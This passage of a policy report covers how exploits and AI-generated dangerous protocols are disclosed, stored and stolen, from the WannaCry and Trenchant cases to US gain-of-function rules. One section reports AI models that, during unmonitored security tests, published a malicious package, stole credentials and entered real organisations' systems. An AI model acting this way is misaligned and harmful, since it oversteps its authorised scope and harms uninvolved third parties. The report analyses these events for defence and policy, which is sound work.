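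If Anthropic privately reported a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer, the manufacturer would have to tell the ministry within two days, possibly months before the public found out. The ministry could use the report to protect Chinese networks, or pass it to state hackers while foreign users remained exposed. A researcher in China who found the same flaw could not legally warn a hospital abroad, which is the kind of sharing that the May revision allows. Export rules may also restrict sending exploit code across borders.

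### Embargo or early warning

The case for warning defenders early is stronger if somebody else may already know about the flaw. Garrity found ledger entries in which the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. If attackers can find the same flaws with those models, an embargo mainly keeps defenders uninformed. A hospital that knows about a flaw can disconnect the vulnerable system or watch it more closely, even without a patch.

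VulnCheck offers weaker evidence for the same point. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, and as withdrawn when the issue was already known. VulnCheck took the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The relevant entries are the 419 withdrawn ones, and Anthropic withdraws findings for other reasons too.

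The argument for an embargo is that a warning can leak to attackers before anyone can fix the flaw. Most organisations cannot repair a component that others maintain, so warning a thousand of them creates a thousand possible sources of a leak without producing a patch. A leak would also endanger organisations that were never warned, and private warnings tend to go to well-connected firms. According to The Next Web, critics complained that Glasswing's members already had a head start, and that the new sharing rules could extend it to their contacts while leaving everyone else behind.

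Whether to warn other users about a flaw before it is patched depends largely on whether they can act on the warning. Suppose Dana works for a hospital group with Glasswing access and finds a flaw in an optional feature of its appointments software. She could tell other hospitals to switch the feature off, send the proof of concept to the maintainer and keep the working exploit to herself. The other hospitals would be safer, and if the warning leaked, an attacker would learn only where to look. If the flaw were in a part of the software that no hospital could switch off, an early warning would help much less, and she would do better to wait for the patch.

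Once attackers are using the flaw, the embargo no longer keeps it from them, so a fast warning is better. Anthropic's seven-day target and the EU's 24-hour rule both reflect this. Even then, the other hospitals need to know which systems to disconnect and what an attack looks like in their logs, and Dana can tell them this without sending the exploit.

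## Thefts of exploit collections and code that escaped AI tests

Intelligence agencies, security firms and defence contractors stored exploits long before AI models could write them, and some lost control of their collections. Three of these losses show the harm weak custody can cause and what a holder can still do after a theft. In 2026, code also escaped from AI developers' own security tests, though no one stole it.

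### The NSA tools behind WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained that tool and others and published them online (Fortune, 2017). How the group got them is not publicly known. On 12 May 2017, about a month after the release, attackers used the stolen exploits to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a victim's files and demands a ransom. It hit at least 150 countries and, according to a separate Fortune article (2017), locked over 200,000 computers. An estimate in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked* (2020) puts the damage from North Korean and Russian attacks with the NSA's tools at more than $10 billion, though WannaCry accounts for only part of that.

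Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month before the theft became public, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. The radio station KNAU (2017) reported speculation that the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing the tool. A statement by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, seemed to confirm this. If so, the NSA responded to the theft by warning the one company that could repair the flaw, and this late warning protected everyone who installed the update in time.

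Many people did not install the patch. Thousands of computers were still vulnerable two months later, and Microsoft had to issue another patch for older systems such as Windows XP. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows 45 days after a patch, a period that would have ended two weeks before WannaCry struck.

Smith accused governments of "stockpiling" flaws that they could not keep safe, and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. A military can discover that a missile is missing by counting its stock, but the NSA still had its own copies of everything the Shadow Brokers took, so counting its files would not have revealed the theft.

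### FireEye publishes the defences

In late November 2020, the security company FireEye investigated an alert and found that someone other than the employee had registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive login codes. According to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021), more than 100 staff worked on the inquiry that followed. They concluded that a foreign intelligence service had broken in and stolen some of FireEye's red-team tools, which its testers use to imitate attackers. While investigating how the intruder got in, they found malicious code hidden in updates to Orion, a business program made by SolarWinds.

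FireEye did not know whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them. On 8 December, FireEye (2020) announced the theft and released hundreds of countermeasures. Many were detection rules, which describe features of a program or its network traffic so that security software can recognise it. FireEye wrote them in formats that publicly available security software could read and shared them with the US Department of Homeland Security. It also listed the published vulnerabilities that organisations should patch to make the stolen tools less effective.

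CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had received no reports of malicious use of the tools when it issued its alert, *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020). In late February 2021, Mandia still had no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack. The detection rules may explain only part of this good result. The collection contained no zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, and FireEye had already released many of the tools to the public. A state with skilled hackers may have had little use for the rest.

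FireEye could respond within about two weeks because it still had the tools, could identify the ones the intruder had accessed, and had a large staff of specialists. A small testing firm would probably need help, and the AI developer could provide some if it still had its own copy of the exploit.

Publishing detection rules is riskier when the stolen exploit attacks an unpatched flaw, because attackers can use a precise rule to help find the flaw. In that case, the holder could share the rules only with security vendors and the software's maintainer until a patch is ready.

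Mandia also told Congress that companies hesitate to report breaches because they fear lawsuits, a lower share price and bad publicity. He proposed a confidential reporting scheme with legal protection, modelled on the one US aviation uses for safety incidents. A similar scheme could help with stolen AI outputs, since OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum does not require customers to report the theft of a saved exploit.

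### The Trenchant insider

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, sells zero-day exploits and other hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. It kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection. From April 2022, one of its executives, Peter Williams, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. According to *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025), he copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's Washington and Sydney offices. He then removed anything in the code that pointed to him or the company and sent the code to the broker.

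In October 2024, two and a half years after Williams's first deal, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. The tip probably came from the FBI. Williams became general manager that month, and the company put him in charge of the internal investigation, which found no breach of the secure network beyond a former employee's improper use of the internet. Trenchant fired one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors said Williams let the man take the blame.

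Williams kept selling while the FBI investigated, and signed a $500,000 contract in June 2025. The next month, FBI agents asked him how someone might take code from the network unnoticed. He described copying it to a portable device, the method he later admitted using.

He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, as Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, the estimated loss to the company.

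The wider harm is harder to measure. The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian broker, Operation Zero, and said it had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams recognised code he had written and sold in use by a South Korean broker, and then sold the Russians at least one more tool. His lawyer argued that he had chosen the products least likely to cause harm. The public court papers do not identify the exploits, so outsiders cannot judge that claim or use the papers to work out which software to patch.

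Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) shows more clearly what happens after an exploit changes hands. It traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. Google first saw parts of the kit in February, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, Google found it on many fake Chinese finance sites, where criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency.

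L3Harris probably built the kit, according to *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). Two former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Google could not establish how the kit had spread, so the kit's link to Williams's sales is unproven. Google did find that one of the exploits targeted a flaw Apple had patched in January 2024. Criminals were still using the exploit nearly two years later against people who had not updated their phones.

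### Code that left AI tests in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. To measure the models' full abilities, it had run them without the classifiers and monitoring it applies to public versions. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code.

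The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's login credentials to a collection point, and Claude used them to reach more of the company's systems.

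PyPI's security software removed the package automatically. This stopped further downloads but could not delete copies already installed or retrieve the stolen credentials. Anthropic later gave PyPI's staff technical details to help them recognise the package.

Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The OpenAI models also breached other organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations*. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

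In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Some of that data may now be in Anthropic's test records, next to a description of the attack. Anthropic did not say in its disclosure whether it would delete any of the data.

More people were also about to see the records. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, would see every transcript. It also planned to publish a "lightly redacted" transcript of the run that produced the malicious package. There is a good case for releasing such records, because outsiders need them to check Anthropic's account. But Anthropic does not let security firms show clients raw output, and it did not specify what it would cut from the transcript before publishing it.

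Rules about saved files would not have prevented these incidents, because the code got out before anyone had read it. Custody of outputs from autonomous agents therefore has to begin while the model is still working. Anthropic's list of the precautions it missed included checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the logs during them.

### Copying, inventories, countermeasures and deletion

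Disconnecting a network from the internet makes theft much harder for outsiders, but it doesn't stop an insider like Williams from copying files to a hard drive. Background checks, which Anthropic requires for its higher tiers of security access, might not have stopped him either. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, and earned more than $2.25 million at Trenchant during the years of the thefts. Blocking portable drives and requiring a second person to approve each copy would have been better controls. The record of copies should also have gone to someone he had no authority over, since he oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts.

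Dana's firm, the small testing company in the hypothetical hospital case, could not afford a separate network. It could keep its exploits in one restricted repository that records each download, and bar testers from saving them anywhere else. If the owner were the thief, though, he could probably alter the record, so an outside accountant or lawyer should also get a copy.

An inventory lists the exploits a firm holds, the flaw each one attacks and who has copies. After a theft, the firm can use it to identify which maintainers and clients to warn. The inventory need not contain code, because a cryptographic fingerprint is enough to identify a file. The firm should still store it apart from the exploits, since a list of unpatched flaws would help a thief even without the code.

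Anthropic used its test records as a kind of inventory that it could search for incidents. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic would have lost the evidence of it before the July review if it had deleted the records after 30 days, the minimum retention period for customers of its most capable models.

Holders can also prepare countermeasures before a theft. FireEye wrote its detection rules after it discovered the intrusion, when the thief already had the tools. Dana could write a detection rule and draft a warning to the maintainer on the day she finishes an exploit, when she understands it best. The model that wrote the code could help with both. If someone then stole her laptop, the firm could send the warning within hours.

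Of these controls, only deletion leaves nothing to steal, but it suits some holders better than others. The NSA and FireEye kept their tools because they expected to use them again. Dana wrote her exploit for one hospital, and she has little reason to keep it once the hospital has installed the patch and she has retested the site. The Coruna kit shows the risk of keeping old exploits on the assumption that a patch has made them harmless.

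### When a model can write the exploit again

These thefts are an imperfect guide to AI outputs because the stolen exploits were mostly scarce and expensive. Williams's first contract was worth about $240,000 and a later one $2 million. Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million for tools to break into phones. A researcher quoted in Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* said Coruna had cost millions of dollars to develop. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview usually wrote a working exploit at the first attempt in Anthropic's tests. The best-protected phones may be harder to break into than the targets in those tests, but a vetted user who deletes an ordinary exploit can often get the model to write another.

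One argument against guarding the files is that a thief with a comparable model could generate an exploit faster than he could break into Dana's laptop. If enough attackers had such models, money spent on locking up exploits would do more good if spent on patches. Stolen exploits also stop working as the target software changes, which is why Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams $10,000 a month for follow-up support. A buyer with a model would not need a supplier like him. On this view, developers should focus on who can use the model and worry less about what users save.

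But the same ability to repair old code could make a stolen collection more useful. A thief who once needed an expert to fix an exploit that stopped working after an update could now ask a model to repair it. Google warned that several groups had acquired advanced techniques from the Coruna kit that they could adapt to newly discovered flaws, and a capable model would presumably make adapting them easier.

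A thief may also lack access to a suitable model, because developers block exploit requests from the general public. Asking a monitored model for the same code would risk an alert, but the developer cannot see him open a stolen file. The stolen file will lose this advantage if unrestricted models become as capable as the restricted ones.

Even with a good model, the thief needs to know where the flaw is. Dana can regenerate an exploit quickly because she has already found the flaw and has her notes. Someone who didn't know about it would first have to search the software, and might search the wrong part. A stolen exploit for an unpublished flaw gives the thief its location along with the code.

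Making exploits easier to generate also increases the number of places to protect. Trenchant kept its tools on one secure network, whereas a trusted-access programme lets many small firms produce exploits every week, and each firm has laptops, backups and clients. An average file may be worth far less than one of those Williams stole, but a thief has many more chances to find one that works.

Detection rules may also become less reliable. FireEye was defending against a fixed set of tools, but an attacker with a model could rewrite a stolen exploit until the rules no longer matched it. Rules that detect attempts to exploit the flaw would be harder to evade than rules that match a particular file.

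Users lose less by deleting code when a model can easily write it again. If the flaw is public and the hospital has patched it, Dana can delete her code and have the model write a new version if the problem returns, provided she still has her exemption. She should keep the inventory entry and the fingerprint. The new version may not behave exactly like the old one. If the flaw is secret and unpatched, the maintainer may need her original code to test a fix, so she has to keep it while it would be most valuable to a thief.

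## Biology's rules on publishing dangerous research, from H5N1 to AI-generated protocols

Security researchers can set a date for publishing an exploit because a patch will eventually make it less useful. Biologists rarely have an equivalent fix, so they have argued over whether to publish dangerous methods at all, and over who may see the parts a journal leaves out. The US government has written several policies on such research since 2012. They apply mainly to laboratory work at institutions that take federal money, and they largely don't cover protocols that a model writes for a private company and nobody carries out.

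### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

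In October the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. Its members deliberated for five and a half weeks, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work.

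The government passed this on to the scientists and editors as a non-binding recommendation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2011) announced that officials were working on a way to share the missing details securely with people who had a legitimate need for them.

No system existed for giving genuine researchers the details of the H5N1 studies. John Steinbruner, a security scholar, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and realised that the government would need one, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* put off their decision until they knew how those researchers would get the details. *Science* wanted "a written, transparent plan", according to a statement that Discover reproduced.

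The journals agreed in principle to cut details from the papers if the government built the system. But experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that restricted distribution was impractical, as Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists and health officials around the world could have the full papers, and keep them from passing the papers on. The journals, their peer reviewers and the board already had copies.

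The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted to publish only one of the papers, criticised the process in a letter to NIH.

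The government accepted the new advice on 20 April (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*). Fouchier also had to get a Dutch export licence. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

The board took less than six weeks to decide what the journals should leave out. Over the next four months, nobody set up custody of the omitted material, so the practical choice was between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful to flu researchers. A request to withhold material only works if a named person is ready to hold it and respond to people who ask for it.

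### The botulinum gene withheld in 2013

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, scientists at the California Department of Public Health, reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in a sample from a sick infant. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins would not protect people against it. On their own initiative, they left the toxin gene's sequence out of the paper and out of the public database where biologists normally deposit such data. They planned to release it once an effective antitoxin was available.

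Their plan resembled coordinated disclosure, with an antitoxin in place of the patch. It worked better than the request to the flu researchers, partly because only one laboratory held the sequence and partly because a sequence is easy to leave out of a paper. A protocol has no single part that can be withheld as easily.

Secrecy also meant that other laboratories could not properly check the claim from the paper alone. When federal scientists later tested the toxin, they concluded that it was a hybrid of known types and an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The danger that had justified the secrecy was smaller than it had seemed, and the sequence is now public.

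### The US policy of May 2024

The U.S. government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in the same week that the board reversed itself on bird flu. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular reviews of research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but only research that the government funded or conducted. Officials added rules for institutions in 2014 and for potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the rules on enhanced pathogens back to the publications of 2012.

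In May 2024 the White House merged the three policies into one, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). It defined dual-use research of concern as life-science research that can "be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could misapply to do harm with little or no modification. The misuse had to pose a significant threat to public health and safety, agriculture, the environment, materiel or national security. "Reasonably anticipated" meant that experts would see a non-trivial chance of the outcome, which excluded outcomes that were possible but highly unlikely.

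A dangerous protocol is information, so it could fit that definition. But the definition alone did not trigger a review. Research fell into Category 1 only if it passed three tests:

- it involved a listed agent or toxin, such as those the government already regulates as "select agents";
- experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment;
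- it met the definition of dual-use research of concern.

Category 2 covered work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It applied if experts expected the research to make such a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, or to recreate one that had died out. The policy called the result a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

Review went through four stages:

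1. The lead scientist checked the proposal against the lists and told the funding agency if it might be covered.
2. If the agency was considering the proposal for funding, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution confirmed the category, weighed risks and benefits, and drafted a plan to reduce the risks.
3. The agency reviewed Category 1 work itself. For Category 2, it sent the proposal to a panel at its parent department, with experts in security, ethics and public health among others.
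4. The experiments could begin only after the agency had approved the plan.

Scientists also had to communicate their results responsibly and follow any measures in the approved plan. The government noted that communication happens throughout a project, "not only at the point of publication", so an email to a colleague would have counted. Institutions had to account for the organisms and toxins that the research produced and destroy them once nobody needed them, but they had no such duty for the files.

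Work done only on computers fell under voluntary guidance. The government encouraged institutions to oversee research that could lead to computational models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pathogen or a novel agent, and to consider how they would share the results and datasets. The guidance was written with people who build such models in mind, and someone who only asks an existing model for a protocol is not obviously building one.

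### The order of May 2025 and the policy in force now

Institutions had prepared to start following the new rules on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the rules within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or stronger harmful properties.

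The office missed its early September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, more than ten months late. It replaces the 2024 policy and the three before it.

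The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research on a biological agent meets the definition if it aims to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce one or carries a substantial risk of doing so, and if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes overlap heavily with those in the earlier lists, but the policy drops the list of agents, so scientists can no longer avoid review by choosing an unlisted organism. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a shift to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research.

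If a proposal might lead to one of the seven outcomes, the scientist and an institutional committee must assess the risks, and a single independent federal body then advises the funding agency. The body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not covered. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

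Much of this depended on later steps. The government gave itself 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. In one passage it gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and in another it gave them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, 17 November, and keeps projects paused until both the guidance and the review body exist.

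The new policy uses the term "dual use research of concern" only in the titles of the documents it replaces. The change matters for files because the old definition covered research that would provide information someone could misapply, while the new one starts from research "with a biological agent". The consequences that scientists must consider can still include an "information hazard", and a project's safety plan may include strict cybersecurity, limits on transferring technology, and notice to a journal before submission. Those safeguards come closer to custody of files than anything in the 2024 policy, but they apply only to projects that go through federal review.

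The publication rules are mild. If a journal asks, scientists must describe their precautions and say whether their institution reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for this research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Institutions with federal life-science funding must avoid public releases that compromise national security or the safety of research. The rules no longer include the 2024 policy's broader duty to communicate responsibly at every stage.

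The government's policy applies to funding proposals that include plans to make a computationally designed organism. But "purely computational" research, including the design of novel biological agents, is "not prohibited" unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) refers in its headline to another provision, an interagency group that will monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy does not give that group power over anyone's files.

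### The WHO's broader guidance

The WHO published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences in 2022. It addresses governments, scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and companies, and it covers the misuse of knowledge as well as accidents. It applies regardless of who funded the research or whether the organism is on a list. A company that generated a dangerous protocol could use the framework to decide how to store the file and whom to tell.

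The WHO's framework is not binding. The WHO intends countries and institutions to adapt it to their own circumstances, and a company can ignore it unless its government or funders adopt it. American rules are enforced through funding, so an agency can cut off a university's money but has little hold over a company that receives none.

### A company scientist and a protocol nobody carries out

Suppose a small vaccine company has no federal grants, and one of its scientists has a safeguard exemption from an AI developer. She wants to know whether the company's vaccine would still protect people if a dangerous virus changed, so she asks a model to plan an experiment. It writes a detailed protocol for altering the virus. The company decides that the work is too risky and does no laboratory work. She leaves the protocol on a shared drive and emails it to a consultant six months later.

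The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes the U.S. rules in this area as overlapping. Some are binding and others are only guidance, and some cover only listed agents or only federally funded work. The table applies four questions to the protocol and shows what would change if the company had one federal life-science grant for an unrelated project.

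| Question | No federal money | One federal life-science grant |
|---|---|---|
| Does funding bring the work under the 2026 policy? | No. The government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight | Yes, in part. The company must check all its life-science research against the definitions |
| Does a listed agent trigger a rule? | Not by itself. The select-agent rules regulate possession, use and transfer of the organisms and toxins | The same |
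| Does an experiment trigger a rule? | No. She has not done one | Not yet. A proposal for federal funds to make the virus would need review |
| Does publication trigger a rule? | No | Not for a private email. The company must avoid harmful public releases |

Without federal money, the company risks little by ignoring the policy, although doing so could affect its eligibility for later grants and contracts. The government admits in a footnote that it would need further legislation to stop privately funded work everywhere. A single federal grant, even for unrelated work, would require the company to set up a review committee, train its researchers every year and report any privately funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Someone at the company would then at least be responsible for asking about the protocol.

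Under the 2024 policy, she would have first checked whether the virus was a listed agent. The new definition covers any microorganism that can cause disease, so the virus qualifies even if it isn't listed. The change makes little difference here, because the company has a document about the virus but no sample.

AI-generated protocols mostly fall outside the policy because of the kind of experiment it covers. Asking a model for a protocol is arguably research, since the policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics and "all disciplines, methodologies, and applications of biology". If so, a company with a grant would have to check the exercise against the seven outcomes. But a protocol that stays on a drive does not alter a virus, and the policy does not prohibit designing one on a computer. The agencies' guidance would have to settle whether a conversation with a model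 needs to go before the committee. If the company later asked for federal money to carry out the protocol, the plan would need full review, even if the protocol had not changed.

Her email to the consultant passes the material on, and it is the riskiest thing she does. The rules on publishing do not apply because neither journals nor the public see the email. The 2024 duty to communicate responsibly at every stage might have covered it if the work had qualified for review.

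NIH's other planned reform would not close the gap either. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. The draft would cover research "in laboratory settings" at institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026). These institutions would have to report infections, releases and certain exposures, but not the theft of a protocol.

That leaves the developer's contract, which limits what she may use the model for but, in OpenAI's case, does not clearly prohibit the email. Criminal law and export rules may apply, depending on who the consultant is and where he lives. If he tries to carry out the protocol and needs synthetic DNA, the supplier may screen his order. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls these suppliers "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". Their standard was due to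 change on 13 October 2026 to require screening for sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those that resemble a listed sequence, but the promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October. Screening also does not cover a protocol that starts from a virus sample he already has.

### Should the rules reach AI-generated material?

One position is that the rules should still apply at the laboratory stage. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longstanding critic of risky pathogen research, welcomed the July policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He noted, without objecting, that it allows work that stays on a computer. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), he doubted that AI would be good at designing dangerous viruses in the short term. If he is right, most model-written protocols for altering a virus will contain errors, and it makes most sense to intervene when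 someone tries to carry one out.

In March 2025, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The report found that AI tools could help design toxins and other simple biological structures but could not design a working virus from scratch. It named two main obstacles. People still had to make and test whatever a model designed, and models lacked good data on which genetic features make a virus spread or cause disease. The report recommended watching for changes in these conditions, especially new datasets, and planning in advance how to respond.

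Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. These viruses do not infect people, and laboratory work was still necessary. But the result suggests that rules based on what models cannot yet do need frequent revision. The US government plans to review its policy at least every four years, which is slow compared with the pace of these advances.

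Other researchers would regulate the data that models learn from. In February 2026, a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in *Science* a scale of biosecurity data levels, modelled on the safety levels of laboratories. Most biological data would sit at the bottom of the scale and stay open. Controls would be tighter towards the top, which would cover new data from which a model could learn what makes a dangerous human virus more transmissible or more harmful. At the stricter levels, approved scientists could analyse data in a secure computing environment without downloading it.

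The proposal is about training data, and a protocol written by a model is not measured data, but the same method of control would still suit vetted users. If the vaccine scientist could read and edit the protocol only inside a secure environment, she would have no file to put on the shared drive or attach to an email. This would be somewhat less convenient for her, and someone would have to run the environment.

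Journals and preprint servers offer a later check. Editors of leading journals agreed in 2003 that they might sometimes refuse a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits. *Nature* and its sister journals ask authors to declare research with dangerous uses, and may take outside advice on it. The preprint server bioRxiv screens submissions for material that could pose a biosecurity risk. Microsoft researchers and others studied AI-designed toxins, and in 2025 *Science* accepted tiered access to the sequences from their study, an arrangement of a kind that was missing in 2012.

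These checks cover only the finished paper, so they miss the raw output and anything a company never submits. If one outlet refuses a paper, its author can still post it elsewhere.

The most direct option is to extend the old definition of dual-use research of concern to material that a model generates. The definition already covered information, so its wording would need little change. The idea also has some political support: in May 2026, 35 members of the House of Representatives asked for a framework on AI findings that would include hazardous biological ones. However, models could generate more protocols than any committee could review, and most would not merit review. If all 22 voting members of the NSABB attended the 24 hours of calls on the bird flu papers, they spent more than 500 working hours on two manuscripts, not counting reading time. One vetted laboratory could generate fifty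 protocols in an afternoon.

### Delay and the case for review

Scientists have long objected that review slows useful research. In 2012 Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, defended a public debate about the bird flu experiments but warned that it could "delay or even immobilize" important work and its publication. The American Society for Microbiology similarly warned that the 2026 policy could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Unclear rules can add to the delay. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared the policy's wording was too vague.

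Some evidence supports the objection. Publication of the bird flu papers was delayed for months, which also delayed flu researchers who wanted to look for the same mutations in wild viruses. Projects that agencies suspended under the 2025 order were still on hold when the new policy came out more than a year later. A laboratory that cannot tell whether its work is covered may drop a harmless project to be safe.

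Supporters of review reply that it should affect very few projects and can have deadlines. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University called the 2024 policy a strong step towards preventing serious accidents and misuse, and pointed out that "gain of function" covers much research that is not high risk. The 2024 and 2026 policies both gave federal reviewers a 90-day target. The 2026 policy allows a 30-day review in urgent cases, and the 2024 policy let officials suspend the process for a particular pathogen during an emergency. Wain-Hobson also argues that nobody had weighed the risks and benefits of the bird flu experiments before scientists did them, and an early review would have been less disruptive than a dispute over finished papers.

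The objection is much weaker against rules on how to store a file, because saving a protocol to a restricted folder doesn't delay a scientist the way waiting for permission to publish does. The vaccine company could limit who can open the protocol, record who receives it and tell the developer if someone steals it, without asking a committee whether the research should go ahead. The existing policies put these precautions in a plan that only reviewed projects need, so a company that never applies for funding doesn't have to consider them.

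Such a rule would need a simple way to identify the few files that matter, and the 2026 policy could supply one. Scientists who apply for federal money must already declare whether their proposed work might lead to any of the seven outcomes. A vetted user could similarly ask whether carrying out a protocol would require federal review. If so, she would store it securely and restrict access to it, whoever paid for the work. Some users would answer carelessly, and audits of saved files would be more intrusive than audits of grant applications. The test would also miss most chemical weapons, because the policy covers microorganisms and toxins of biological origin, and a synthesis route for a nerve agent involves neither.

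## What researchers did with AI-designed nerve agents and toxins

Two research teams have already had to decide what to do with AI-generated designs for dangerous molecules. In 2021, a small drug company in North Carolina generated a list of possible nerve agents, which it kept and refused to share with anyone. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers and several partner organisations began a study that produced DNA sequences for altered toxins, and the team arranged for a nonprofit to release its data to approved researchers. Both teams used specialised design tools, not chatbots under a safeguard exemption, so their choices are only precedents for what a vetted user might do.

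### 40,000 molecules in under six hours

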